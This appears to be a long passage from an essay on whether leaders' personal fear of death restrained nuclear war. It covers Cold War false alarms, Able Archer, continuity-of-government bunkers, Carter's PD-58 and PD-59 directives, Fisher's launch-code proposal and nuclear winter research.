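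In every account, Savitsky expected to die when he gave the order. Like Castro, he saw no chance of surviving, so the wish to live could not restrain him, and he also cared about not disgracing the navy. Kennedy's and Khrushchev's caution could not influence him because he had no working radio link.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

On 3 June 1980, SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and then 200. Within two minutes, SAC had sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. It did this even when the data looked doubtful, so that an attack would not catch the bombers on the ground. After six minutes, the screens showed 2,020 missiles. Six minutes later, the Pentagon's display also showed 200, and soon it showed 220 land-based missiles as having already landed. In the Pacific, a flying command post took off. The satellites and radars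 had detected nothing, so NORAD then reported that there was no attack, and SAC stood its crews down after 33 minutes.

Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the fault to President Jimmy Carter in the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). When there were no missiles to report, NORAD's computers sent out a string of zeros, but a failing component had begun replacing some of them with twos. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, although NORAD could not make it fail again in tests. Engineers changed the program to catch the error, but the change did not work when the error came back on 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

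Brown told Carter that the situation was very serious but that the "human safeguards" had worked. The officers could see on their own boards that no sensor had detected a launch, so they suspected a false alarm from the beginning.

In his memoir, Robert Gates, who later headed the CIA, recounts a false alarm that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, had described to him. Brzezinski's military assistant woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. A third call cancelled the alarm a minute before he meant to ring Carter. The National Security Archive dates the alarm to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, and the figure of 2,200 fits the June fault, which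 produced twos in the missile count. If the story is accurate, a senior American official believed that he was about to die, and this made him want to retaliate.

### Petrov's alarm and Able Archer

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false. The system showed only a handful of missiles, while he expected a real attack to involve hundreds, and no radar had confirmed the launch. History Hit's *Stanislav Petrov* attributes the error to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

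Petrov's reputation as the man who saved the world is probably exaggerated. Soviet forces were designed mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived, so a warning alone would not necessarily have led to a launch. Miles adds in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that the General Staff accepted Petrov's judgement straight away. Commanders who feared a surprise attack would have questioned it. If Miles is right, the alarm did little harm because Soviet officers did not expect a war that autumn. They might have treated the same signal very differently in October 1962. Torigian (2021) suggests in *Article Review 1024* that the episode may reveal more about the stability of the nuclear standoff than the better-known scare that followed.

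That scare concerned Able Archer, an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters staff rehearsed the decision to use nuclear weapons. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain, later said Moscow had feared that the November 1983 exercise was cover for a real attack. In 1990 the US president's intelligence advisory board concluded that the United States might have placed its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

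Some Soviet forces did go on alert. In an interview published by the National Security Archive (2018), General Viktor Yesin of the Soviet missile forces recalled that his unit and other nuclear units went on "combat alert" during the exercise. American intelligence records released in 2021 indicate that a Soviet air commander in Eastern Europe ordered preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons, and that crews loaded bombs onto several aircraft.

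There is much less evidence that Soviet leaders expected an attack. Gordievsky said that RYaN, an intelligence project for detecting preparations for a nuclear strike, had raised the alarm. Miles, who used the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies, finds that RYaN was still a research project and that its organisers did not settle the list of 292 warning signs until 1986. The Politburo spent its first meeting after the exercise on domestic business. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to simulated nuclear strikes, when leaders who feared an attack would have most wanted to stay on alert. Even Yesin told another interviewer that commanders had known it was only an exercise.

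Miles argues convincingly that the Politburo was calm, but a Soviet pilot with a live bomb could still have misread an American move. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence officer in Europe, saw the Soviet alert and recommended against matching it. His recommendation kept the two sides from reacting to each other's preparations, without any president having to make the decision.

### Whether the safeguards worked

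The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems a major accident becomes more likely over time whatever people do to prevent it. PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019) gives his two conditions as complexity, where parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling, where a failure spreads before anyone can step in. But high-reliability theorists think organisations can run dangerous technology safely if leaders put safety first, staff train constantly and learn from near-misses, and several independent channels check each other. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists these and other conditions.

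Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Nuclear command ought to be an easy case for the optimists, since everyone in the organisation, from the sentry to the president, could die from a serious mistake. But Sagan found a long series of close calls, some of which the safety measures had caused. On 25 October 1962 a guard in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing a fence, which he had mistaken for an intruder, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the signal for war instead, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

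Defenders of the system can reply that people stopped the fighters and caught every other error too. Independent checks rarely fail together. Suppose satellites and radars each give one ten-minute false alarm a year. If the alarms are unrelated, both systems will be wrong at the same time about once in 26,000 years. But if one alarm in a hundred has a cause that affects both systems, they will be wrong together about once a century. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argues that an earlier article, apparently Sagan's, overstated such pitfalls, but accepts that related failures make backups less effective.

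The dispute therefore depends on how independent the checks are. In June 1980 they were independent enough, because the fault was in the computers that passed on the count, not in the sensors. Sagan replies that the circumstances also helped. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles, or if the two countries had been in a crisis, the officers would have been more likely to believe the screens. A crisis is a shared source of error that engineers cannot remove, because it makes everyone in the chain expect an attack at the same time.

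### Locks, hotlines and forces ready to fire

Leaders could not control what a captain or a computer would do, but they could make mistakes less likely, and fear gave them a reason to. In the late 1950s American nuclear bombs sat on allied aircraft in Europe, sometimes guarded by a single American sentry. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered permissive action links for nuclear weapons in Europe. These are locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code. Washington and Moscow set up the hotline in 1963. In 1968, after bombers carrying hydrogen bombs had crashed in Spain and Greenland, the United States stopped keeping armed bombers constantly in the air. In 1976 the American and Soviet governments agreed on a system of urgent messages called NUCFLASH, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

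These measures are good evidence for the argument from self-interest, but deterrence limited how far they could go. A lock that prevents an unauthorised launch can also prevent retaliation if the code never arrives. For this reason, American missile submarines had no such locks throughout the Cold War. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that SAC kept the codes for its land-based missiles at eight zeros until 1977, though the air force denied it.

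Blair also argued that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when American planners added an option to launch while an attack was still on its way. Waiting for the first explosions would have exposed any false alarm, but it would also have risked losing the missiles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union instead developed Perimeter, a system that would let a few officers in a bunker send launch orders if nuclear weapons were exploding and the officers had lost contact with the leadership. Soviet leaders then had less reason to fire on a doubtful warning, since others could retaliate if they were killed. But the final decision would belong to those officers and a largely automatic system.

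A frightened leader could do even less about the other side's mistakes. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that "there should be no errors in such matters". In a draft reply, the Pentagon called his complaint "inaccurate and unacceptable". Seven months later, the faulty chip caused more false alarms.

### What seventy-seven years without nuclear war prove

Two rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and nobody has used one in war in those 77 years. If the yearly risk of nuclear war were a constant *r*, the chance of avoiding one for 77 years would be (1 − *r*)^77, which falls below 5 percent once *r* exceeds about 3.8 percent. The record therefore rules out a higher constant risk at the 95 percent confidence level.

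It rules out very little else. A risk of 1 percent a year would still leave a 46 percent chance of no war. A varying risk, with a one-in-three chance of war in 1962 and half a percent in every other year, would leave about the same chance. Someone who initially thought yearly risks of 0.1 percent and 1 percent were equally likely should now favour the lower one by only two to one.

Even this may be too generous because of survivorship bias, the error of learning only from cases that lasted long enough to be studied. A nuclear war would kill many of the people who might later have calculated its probability. The last column of the table assumes that such a war leaves a tenth as many historians as peace does. It gives the share of all historians, across many possible histories since 1949, who would look back on an unbroken peace.

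| Constant yearly risk | Chance of 77 years without nuclear war | Historians who see no nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 99% |
| 1% | 46% | 90% |
| 2% | 21% | 73% |
| 3.8% | 5% | 35% |

At a yearly risk of 1 percent, more than half of these histories contain a nuclear war, but nine in ten surviving historians look back on none. This reasoning raises the highest yearly risk consistent with the record from 3.8 to about 6.6 percent. It relies on an invented figure, that a tenth of historians survive a nuclear war, and philosophers disagree about whether people should reason as if they were random members of such a group. The correction would be small if most historians survived, and the record would be worthless as evidence if none did.

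Near-misses provide a second kind of evidence, but that record is incomplete too. A worse incident might have killed the people who could report it, and those involved in near-misses often kept quiet. The submarine commanders tried to suppress the story of B-59 for almost 40 years, and Russia has still not declassified its documents on the submarine operation. Brown advised Carter to fix the warning computers "with a minimum of publicity", and the first of the three false alerts of 1980 stayed out of the public record until 2012. Some famous cases were instead exaggerated, as in early accounts of Able Archer that made Moscow look more frightened than it was.

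## Bunkers, evacuation plans and the targeting of leaders

The argument from self-interest starts from the premise that a nuclear war would have killed or ruined the leaders who could start one. Governments spent heavily on trying to keep those leaders alive. Continuity of government is the term for the bunkers, evacuation plans and succession rules intended to keep a state's leadership working through such a war. American planning for it grew under President Dwight Eisenhower. In 1956, according to the Arms Control Association's *Presidents and the ‘Nuclear Football’*, the official in charge of defence mobilisation asked agencies to draft emergency orders in advance, including orders to suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge imprisonment in court.

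### The shelters

The table lists the main sites. The last column is approximate, because governments have kept most of the exact blast ratings secret.

| Site | Ready | Intended occupants | Probable protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven Rock, Pennsylvania | 1953 | Military commanders and staff; estimates run from 1,400 to more than 3,000 people | A near miss, but not an accurate hydrogen bomb |
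| Mount Weather, Virginia | About 1958 | The president, cabinet, Supreme Court and officials; about 2,000 beds | Similar to Raven Rock |
| Greenbrier hotel, West Virginia | 1962 | Congress and aides, about 1,100 people | Fallout, and an explosion 15 to 30 miles away |
| Central Government War Headquarters, Corsham, England | About 1961 | The prime minister and about 4,000 officials and staff | Fallout and distant explosions |
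| Deep shelters in and around Moscow | From the 1950s | Party and military leaders; about 10,000 people by a Pentagon estimate | Possibly some direct hits, at depths of 200 to 300 metres |

The Soviet entry is the least certain because most of it comes from American intelligence published near the end of the Cold War. One shallower Moscow bunker, about 65 metres underground, is now a museum.

The Greenbrier and Corsham sites depended on secrecy. The Greenbrier shelter, built under a luxury hotel, closed soon after the journalist Ted Gup revealed it in 1992. Britain planned to keep the prime minister in London until the last moment. By the late 1960s, planners doubted that Corsham was still secret and decided instead to scatter small groups of officials around the country.

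American planners had a similar problem. A 1980 National Security Council paper noted that the locations of the main relocation sites were public, so the Soviet Union would presumably use as many warheads as it needed to destroy them. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, recalled in *History of the Transformation of Our Strategic Doctrine* (1980) that Kennedy and Nixon had both received reports judging the system inadequate and that neither had fixed it. In 1963 McNamara had proposed a shelter about 3,500 feet under Washington that could survive direct hits from the largest weapons imaginable, but nobody built it.

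Aircraft were harder to hit. From 1961 to 1990 Strategic Air Command always had a command plane in the air, with a general on board who could take over the forces if its headquarters were destroyed. A separate plane stood ready for the president, and in February 1977 Carter became the first president to fly in its new model, the E-4A, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation. Hamre, Davison and Tarpgaard (1981) warned Congress in *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications* that when the plane eventually had to land, the runways and support equipment it needed might no longer exist. According to the National Security Archive, a general on the Joint Staff told Odom that the plane was "not really where the President wants to be" in a crisis.

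### Getting the president out of Washington

Eisenhower became the first president to fly in a helicopter on 12 July 1957, during an evacuation drill. By then, according to Ghosts of DC's *Eisenhower's First Helicopter Flight from the White House South Lawn* (2012), the government no longer took escape by motorcade seriously. Time's *The Doomsday Blueprints* describes a secret helicopter unit in Pennsylvania that would fetch the president when an attack seemed imminent and fly him to a shelter inside a mountain. The unit's base was about 90 miles from Washington, most of an hour's flight in the helicopters of the time, so it could reach the president before a bomber arrived but not before a missile did.

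Carter's staff found the White House emergency procedures "neglected, rusty, and out of date", according to the National Security Council's *NSC Annual Report* (1977). They began holding drills, and a memo published by the National Security Archive gives the times for one on 9 July 1977.

| Minutes and seconds from the start | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The drill begins |
| 3:10 | The airport control tower gives clearance |
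| 7:50 | Helicopters reach the South Lawn |
| 15:43 | Helicopters reach the command plane |
| 19:00 | The command plane takes off |

This was a good result for people who knew what they were doing, though Odom delayed them by about a minute by running across the lawn to board. According to the memo, the helicopter's tail could have swung round and killed him.

An intercontinental missile would have hit 25 to 30 minutes after it was detected. If officers needed three minutes to check the warning and raise the alarm, the plane would have taken off three to eight minutes before the warheads landed. It would have needed that time to get clear of its air base, a likely target.

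By Hamre and colleagues' figures, a missile from a submarine could arrive within 15 minutes of launch, and possibly sooner near the coast. With the same three-minute delay, the president would still have been in the helicopter when it hit. *Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack* (Burr, 2012) describes a worst case in which an enemy could disrupt communications and cut the warning to seven minutes. In that time, the helicopter would not have reached the White House.

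The president also needed those minutes to decide whether to retaliate. A 1978 Defense Science Board report, which Burr quotes, concluded that a president in Washington could either command the forces until he was killed or try to escape, "but not both".

A president could have avoided all this by leaving days earlier. The National Security Council paper cites an intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union would need at least eight days to prepare for a war in Europe. But leaving early might have looked like preparation for an American attack and given Soviet leaders more reason to strike first. Kennedy stayed in Washington during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

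So the first premise holds for an American president caught by surprise. It is weaker for a president who had evacuated in time, and perhaps for Soviet leaders. They had deeper shelters and, by American accounts, private underground railway lines to reach them.

### Leaders who did not want to go

Some leaders said they would not use the plans made for them. Thomas Reed, an aide to Ronald Reagan, recalled Reagan saying that he wanted to stay in his office and that getting into the helicopter was the vice-president's job. In October 1962 Robert Kennedy told a colleague he would stay at his home in Virginia. Jacqueline Kennedy said in a 1964 interview that she had asked her husband not to send her away during the crisis, because she and the children would rather die with him than live without him.

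The exclusion of families was a common problem with evacuation plans. On 26 October 1962, the day before the U-2 was shot down, the government issued the Office of Emergency Planning's *Emergency Evacuation Plan for the Justices of the Supreme Court* (1962). Under the plan, a helicopter would collect the nine justices and five congressional leaders near the Capitol. By one account, Chief Justice Earl Warren had returned his evacuation pass when he learned that his wife would not get one. Former House Speaker Tip O'Neill told Gup that he had lost interest in the Greenbrier plan for the same reason.

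Their objections are believable, because a place in a shelter would not have saved the people they cared about most. Still, it was easy to object when no missiles were coming, and some of these people might have taken the helicopter in a real attack.

### What a bunker leaves exposed

A leader who reached a shelter would have had little left to govern. The Black Vault describes an American emergency plan called D-Minus, which assumed that an attack would kill 48 million people immediately. It also assumed that local gangs would replace national society, the financial system would collapse, and radiation sickness among the staff would leave the relocation sites barely working. A White House memo quoted by Time records a speaker, apparently Eisenhower, predicting that the government would be "running soup kitchens" for a bewildered population.

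The first-strike formula gives a rough idea of how much a shelter could change a leader's incentives. Suppose a leader cares only about staying alive, counts death as a loss of 100 and would gain 10 from a successful attack. Without a shelter, the leader would attack if the chance of completely disarming the enemy exceeded 91 percent. A shelter that gives a 50 percent chance of survival halves the expected loss and lowers the threshold to 83 percent.

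If the leader also values family, office and country, and would lose 1,000 in all from retaliation, the same shelter still reduces that loss by only 50, and the threshold stays at about 99 percent. Even a perfect shelter would lower it only to 98.9 percent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a bunker matters most to a leader who values little besides survival. Even with a bunker, a selfish leader who enjoys power would lose most of what made the job attractive.

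Wellerstein (2012) suggests in *The Heart of Deterrence* that bunkers could create a moral hazard, in which people take more risks because others would suffer the consequences. A leader with a shelter under a mountain might be risking everyone else's lives. Wellerstein also points out that the shelter wouldn't hold everyone the leader loves.

Researchers have not established that better-sheltered leaders took more risks. This is hard to test because governments build shelters when they already expect trouble. The Berlin and Cuban crises came just as several of the big Western sites were opening, but the growing Soviet arsenal helps explain both the crises and the shelters. Individual cases show no consistent pattern. Castro was in a bunker when he called for a nuclear strike, but he expected Cuba to be destroyed. In 1973 Nixon broke up the office responsible for emergency preparedness, yet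 his administration put nuclear forces on alert that October.

The nearest statistical evidence concerns a different personal danger, being overthrown by force. Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans find in *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011) that leaders who face this risk are more likely to start international conflicts, which can help them by distracting or weakening their rivals at home. This shows that leaders in personal danger are not always cautious, but it is not evidence that exposure to nuclear war makes them reckless, because a nuclear war would be much less likely to help them.

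### PD-58 and the survival of the presidency

On 30 June 1980 Carter signed PD-58, a directive on continuity of government. The White House's *Presidential Directive NSC–58* (1980) required the presidency to survive a nuclear attack, even a prolonged one, and to be able to command the armed forces, negotiate with the enemy and direct the country's recovery.

The National Security Council's staff had compared several ways of doing this. A converted missile submarine would be hard to find, but a president could not board it in time, and transmitting would reveal its position. A Soviet submarine could follow a surface ship. The most cost-effective option seemed to be moving possible successors at random among ordinary buildings such as motels, schools and armouries, with two to four support teams for each successor. The moves would have to continue for 30 days.

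The directive called for a system that could support at least five successors by 1984 and ten by the late 1980s. In the meantime, Carter could use Operation Treetop to disperse five potential successors whenever a crisis looked dangerous enough.

PD-58 was designed to keep the presidency functioning, whoever held the office. Planning for ten successors makes sense only if the president may well be dead. Such planning would make a decapitation strike (an attack meant to kill a country's leaders or cut them off from their forces) less attractive to an enemy, but it would not make the president much safer. The directive is therefore weak evidence that continuity planning freed presidents from personal danger.

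It also addressed a danger that earlier plans had made worse. Nukewatch's *U.S. Had Plans for “Full Nuclear Response” In Event President Killed* summarises the instructions that applied if the president died or disappeared during an attack. American forces were to strike both the Soviet Union and China, whoever was responsible and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. President Lyndon Johnson changed the instructions in 1968 to allow a smaller response. Until then, killing the president could have removed the one person with the authority to hold back.

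### PD-59 and the threat to Soviet leaders

Each superpower planned to attack the other's leaders. The CIA's *Soviet Doctrine for Nuclear Strikes on Command and Communications Systems* (1975) found that Soviet military writers ranked Western command centres, including national leaders, second only to nuclear forces as targets. American guidance from 1974 also listed political and military leaders as targets.

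Carter's directive PD-59, signed on 25 July 1980, gave more weight to targeting Soviet leaders. According to the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012), the first American response to a Soviet nuclear attack would mainly hit "military and control targets". Planners also had to prepare attacks on the Soviet system of political control, and a president could order these attacks at once or hold them back for later. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Carter War Plan Released* (2012) describes the aim as threatening the Soviet Union's ability to fight a nuclear war and "maintain its power".

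The reasoning applied the argument from self-interest to an enemy, holding that a threat should endanger whatever the other side's leaders value most. The Soviet government had spent heavily on protecting its leaders, and many American officials concluded that it cared more about its own survival and control than about its citizens. If so, a threat to kill civilians might deter it less than a threat to end the Communist Party's control of the country.

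Carter's advisers disagreed about what most deterred Soviet leaders. At a meeting in April 1979, Brzezinski and Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought it was the danger to the Soviet population, but Harold Brown, the defence secretary, disagreed. The review behind PD-59 had also assumed that Soviet leaders believed they could win a nuclear war. Later research suggests that they did not believe this, so deterring them may not have required the additional threat.

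The most serious objection was that dead leaders cannot surrender or order a ceasefire. When newspapers revealed the directive that August, Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists asked who would be left to "turn off the war" if American weapons had destroyed the Soviet command centres. Carter (1980) had written in *Presidential Directive/NSC-59* that the United States should preserve the chance to end a war by bargaining. Holding back the attacks on political targets partly answered this objection. An earlier American war plan had likewise included an option that spared the Soviet government so that the two sides could negotiate. But many command centres were in or near Moscow, and Soviet leaders under attack could hardly have known which targets the Americans were sparing.

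A threat to leaders could also make them launch sooner, because a leader who expects to die in the first minutes of a war has less reason to wait for proof that a warning is real. Stone warned that such a threat would encourage launching on warning. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's main adviser on Soviet affairs, thought it would make Soviet leaders feel more vulnerable and the nuclear balance less stable.

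### Fisher's proposal

In the mid-1980s the physicist Owen Chamberlain suggested that the 200 most important political and military figures in each superpower should send a relative to live in the other, so that leaders would feel the danger to somebody close to them. He called the idea a gimmick, but Wellerstein points out that ordinary people's children were already hostages in this sense, and the scheme would only have made leaders notice it.

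Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor and negotiation specialist, had made a better-known proposal in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 1981. He wanted to implant a capsule containing the launch codes next to the heart of a volunteer, who would carry a butcher's knife and accompany the president. To use nuclear weapons, the president would first have to kill the volunteer and cut out the capsule. Fisher imagined a president approving "SIOP Plan One", a reference to the American nuclear war plan, and thought that such jargon made the deaths feel remote.

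Fisher's plan relies on the president's reluctance to kill, not on any danger to the president. It assumes that a president who has to kill one person by hand will better understand what killing tens of millions means. There is some evidence that physical distance from a victim matters. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, about 65 percent of participants gave what they thought was the maximum electric shock to a man in another room. In a version where participants had to force the man's hand onto a metal plate, 30 percent gave the maximum. Those who refused were reluctant to hurt the man in front of them, rather than any larger number of victims.

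Fisher's friends in the Pentagon were horrified. They said having to kill someone would distort the president's judgement, and the president "might never push the button". Task & Purpose reports that many commentators think the scheme would ruin the credibility of American deterrence. The scheme would apply to retaliation as well as to a first strike, so an enemy might hope that the president could not go through with retaliation.

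The damage might be smaller than they feared. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from a strike that went unanswered and lose 1,000 from retaliation. If the attacker thought there was only an even chance that the president could kill the volunteer, it would still need a 98 percent chance of destroying every American weapon for the strike to be worthwhile, compared with 99 percent if retaliation were certain.

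## Films, briefings and nuclear winter science in the 1980s

Presidents had heard since the 1950s that a nuclear war would kill tens of millions of people, and Fisher wanted them to feel what that meant. The argument from self-interest assumes that knowing this changed their decisions. In the 1980s, a television film, several briefings and new research on nuclear winter made nuclear war easier to picture. By the end of the decade, the two superpowers were destroying some of their missiles, and some people credit the film or the research.

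### Psychic numbing

The psychologist Paul Slovic uses the term "psychic numbing" to describe how people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. In a 1997 study by Slovic and colleagues, people valued aid that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp more when the camp held 11,000 refugees than when it held 250,000. If concern grew with the square root of the number of deaths, 2 million deaths would feel only about 4.5 times as bad as 100,000, rather than 20 times.

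Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, looked for the same effect in decisions about nuclear weapons. They asked 2,957 American adults to imagine a ground war with Iran that the United States expected to win. A nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner and, in most versions, prevent any further American deaths. Among participants told that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 percent preferred it to fighting on, compared with 27.6 percent of those told it would kill 2 million. Projected American deaths had a much larger effect on support. Support for the smaller strike was 13.8 percent when the story gave no figure for American deaths and 50 percent when it projected 40,000.

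The researchers then offered everyone both strikes at once. Among participants who had first considered the larger strike, support for it fell to 5.1 percent, but support for one strike or the other rose to 40 percent. Killing 100,000 people apparently looked moderate beside killing 2 million. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Slovic and Lin (2026) treat this as a warning about giving presidents more nuclear options. The warning needs qualifying, because total support barely moved among participants who had first considered the smaller strike, from 31.6 to 32.2 percent.

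Slovic and Lin also argue that an immediate goal, such as saving troops, can lead people to neglect remote consequences, such as ruined harvests. More accurate information, from AI or any other source, would not solve this, since the participants had exact casualty figures and still gave them little weight.

The participants were not leaders, and they were weighing other people's deaths. Psychic numbing should dull a leader's fear of dying less, because that fear concerns one person the leader already cares about. It mainly threatens restraint that comes from caring about a country or humanity.

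### What earlier briefings changed

In November 1958 Dwight Eisenhower heard a report from the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a secret group that estimated the results of nuclear war. According to the National Security Archive (2014), its scenario projected the deaths of 50 million of 179 million Americans, and of 196 million people in the Soviet Union, China and their allies within a month. Eisenhower said there was "a human limit" to the devastation people could endure, and that it would be wrong to require the complete pulverisation of the Soviet Union. He asked for a study of which targets would best deter an attack. That study led to the first unified American war plan, finished in 1960. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) describes the plan as aiming at 1,043 points and says it would have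 produced more radiation than the Joint Chiefs' own limits allowed.

John F. Kennedy heard his first such report on 20 July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The report described a hypothetical Soviet surprise attack in 1963 that would kill 48 to 71 million Americans outright, and an American retaliation that would kill about twice as many people in the Soviet Union and China. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, called the briefing "an awesome experience". Kennedy once told Rusk, "And we call ourselves the human race," and the National Security Archive thinks he may have said it after this meeting.

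Kennedy was evidently dismayed, but he also asked what damage an American first strike would do, according to a memorandum published in The American Prospect (1994). Five days later he asked Congress for another $3.25 billion for the armed forces and told Americans to prepare fallout shelters. By 1963 the subcommittee had concluded that neither country could avoid very severe damage, even if the United States struck first, and Kennedy called this a stalemate.

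Hines, Mishulovich and Shull interviewed General Andrian Danilevich, a Soviet General Staff officer, for their Pentagon study, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. Danilevich said that in 1972 officers told Leonid Brezhnev and other leaders that an American first strike would kill 80 million Soviet citizens, destroy 85 percent of the country's industry and reduce the armed forces to a thousandth of their strength. Brezhnev then had to press a button to launch three real missiles with dummy warheads. He was pale, his hand trembled, and he repeatedly asked the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, "are you sure this is just an exercise?"

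Brezhnev seems to have reacted to his fear partly by avoiding the subject. Danilevich said that Brezhnev disliked thinking about military questions, so he left them to the defence minister. The General Staff suppressed the study's conclusions as bad for morale, and later studies assumed that more warheads would fail or miss, which made a nuclear war look less terrible. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union resumed its build-up without considering what using the weapons would do. Brezhnev's fear may also have contributed to his signing the ABM Treaty and the companion freeze on missile launchers in 1972, but Danilevich did not make that connection.

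Danilevich was speaking 18 to 20 years later, and the story has no second witness. Hines and colleagues worked from notes in 1990 and from a tape in 1992, and many of their Soviet subjects were uncomfortable being recorded. Danilevich also had reason to present the General Staff as better informed than the politicians. But in both interviews he described Brezhnev trembling, so he at least told the story consistently.

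He also described a briefing that considerably changed Fidel Castro's position. In the early 1980s, he said, Castro again pressed for a harder Soviet line, including nuclear strikes, until officers explained what strikes on the United States would do to Cuba's environment. In 1962 Castro had been ready to accept Cuba's destruction, but he thought then that an invasion was about to destroy it anyway.

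### The nuclear winter hypothesis

American estimates of deaths in a nuclear war counted blast, fire, radiation and some starvation, but not a change in the climate. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that the fires after a nuclear war could fill the air with enough smoke to darken the sky at noon. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, known by their initials as TTAPS, calculated the smoke's effect on temperature in a paper in *Science* in December 1983.

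In the main scenario, explosions totalling 5,000 megatons set fire to cities and forests, producing about 225 million tons of smoke. Burning oil, plastic and asphalt make the smoke very black. Heat from the fires carries it high into the atmosphere, where rain is slow to wash it out, and winds spread it around the Northern Hemisphere within a week or two.

The soot then absorbs sunlight. The share of direct sunlight that gets through is e^−τ, where τ (tau) is the optical depth, a measure of how much absorbing and scattering material is in the way. At an optical depth of 2, about 14 percent gets through, and at 4, about 2 percent. The sun heats the smoke instead of the ground, while the ground keeps losing heat as infrared radiation, which soot blocks much less. Temperatures far from the sea fall to between −15 and −25°C, even in summer. TTAPS calculated that as little as 100 megatons could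 cause months of frost if the bombs fell on city centres, because the result depends more on what burns than on the size of the explosions.

If this was right, a country could ruin itself by attacking even if its enemy never fired back, as Sagan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that winter. The first-strike formula shows how much this would matter. Let *W* be the climate damage that the attacker does to itself whether or not the enemy retaliates. Striking now beats peace only if

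*p* > (*D* + *W*) / (*V* + *D*).

With *V* = 10 and *D* = 100, as before, a *W* of 5 raises the threshold from 0.91 to 0.95. Once *W* reaches 10, the value of a perfect victory, no strike is worthwhile. Climate damage also makes fear of a surprise attack a weaker reason to strike first. In the earlier example, a leader who saw a one-in-five chance of being attacked had a threshold of 0.71. If an attack by either side would cause climate damage of 40, that leader would gain nothing by striking first either. Nuclear winter resembles loss of control of an AI system more closely than retaliation does, because in both cases the person responsible would suffer without anyone deciding to punish them.

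TTAPS used a one-dimensional model, which follows a single column of air and leaves out winds, seasons and the warmth of the oceans. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and reported in *Foreign Affairs* in 1986 that the cooling would be much milder, roughly 10 to 15 degrees after a summer war. They thought "nuclear fall" was a better name than "nuclear winter", and critics of the original study preferred "nuclear autumn". Thompson and Schneider thought the chance of a climate apocalypse was now vanishingly small, but they still expected serious damage to food supplies.

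In 1983, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov in Moscow ran a three-dimensional climate model and found severe cooling. They adapted the model from an American one and used the TTAPS smoke estimates, so their result was not fully independent. Vitalii Tsygichko, a Soviet military analyst cited by Burr and Savranskaya, said that he and other analysts had discussed climate effects years before American scientists published on them. But Hines and colleagues concluded that this work did not reach decision-makers until the early 1980s.

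Sagan's reputation suffered in 1991, when Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells. Sagan had warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming in much of Asia. The smoke darkened the Gulf but mostly stayed low.

### What newer models find

Interest in nuclear winter revived in 2007, when Alan Robock, Stenchikov and colleagues used a modern climate model that included the oceans. In the model, sunlight heated the soot and lifted it into the stratosphere, above the rain, where it stayed for years instead of weeks. With 150 million tons of soot, the average global temperature fell by 7 to 8 degrees and was still 4 degrees lower after a decade. In another study, they found that 5 million tons, from a war in which India and Pakistan used 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs, would cool the world by about 1.25 degrees.

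In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated how nuclear winter would affect the food supply. They modelled crops and fisheries and assumed that countries stopped trading food.

| War | Soot (million tons) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger arsenals | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
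| United States and Russia | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In each case famine kills many times more people than the bombs do, and most of its victims live in countries that took no part in the war.

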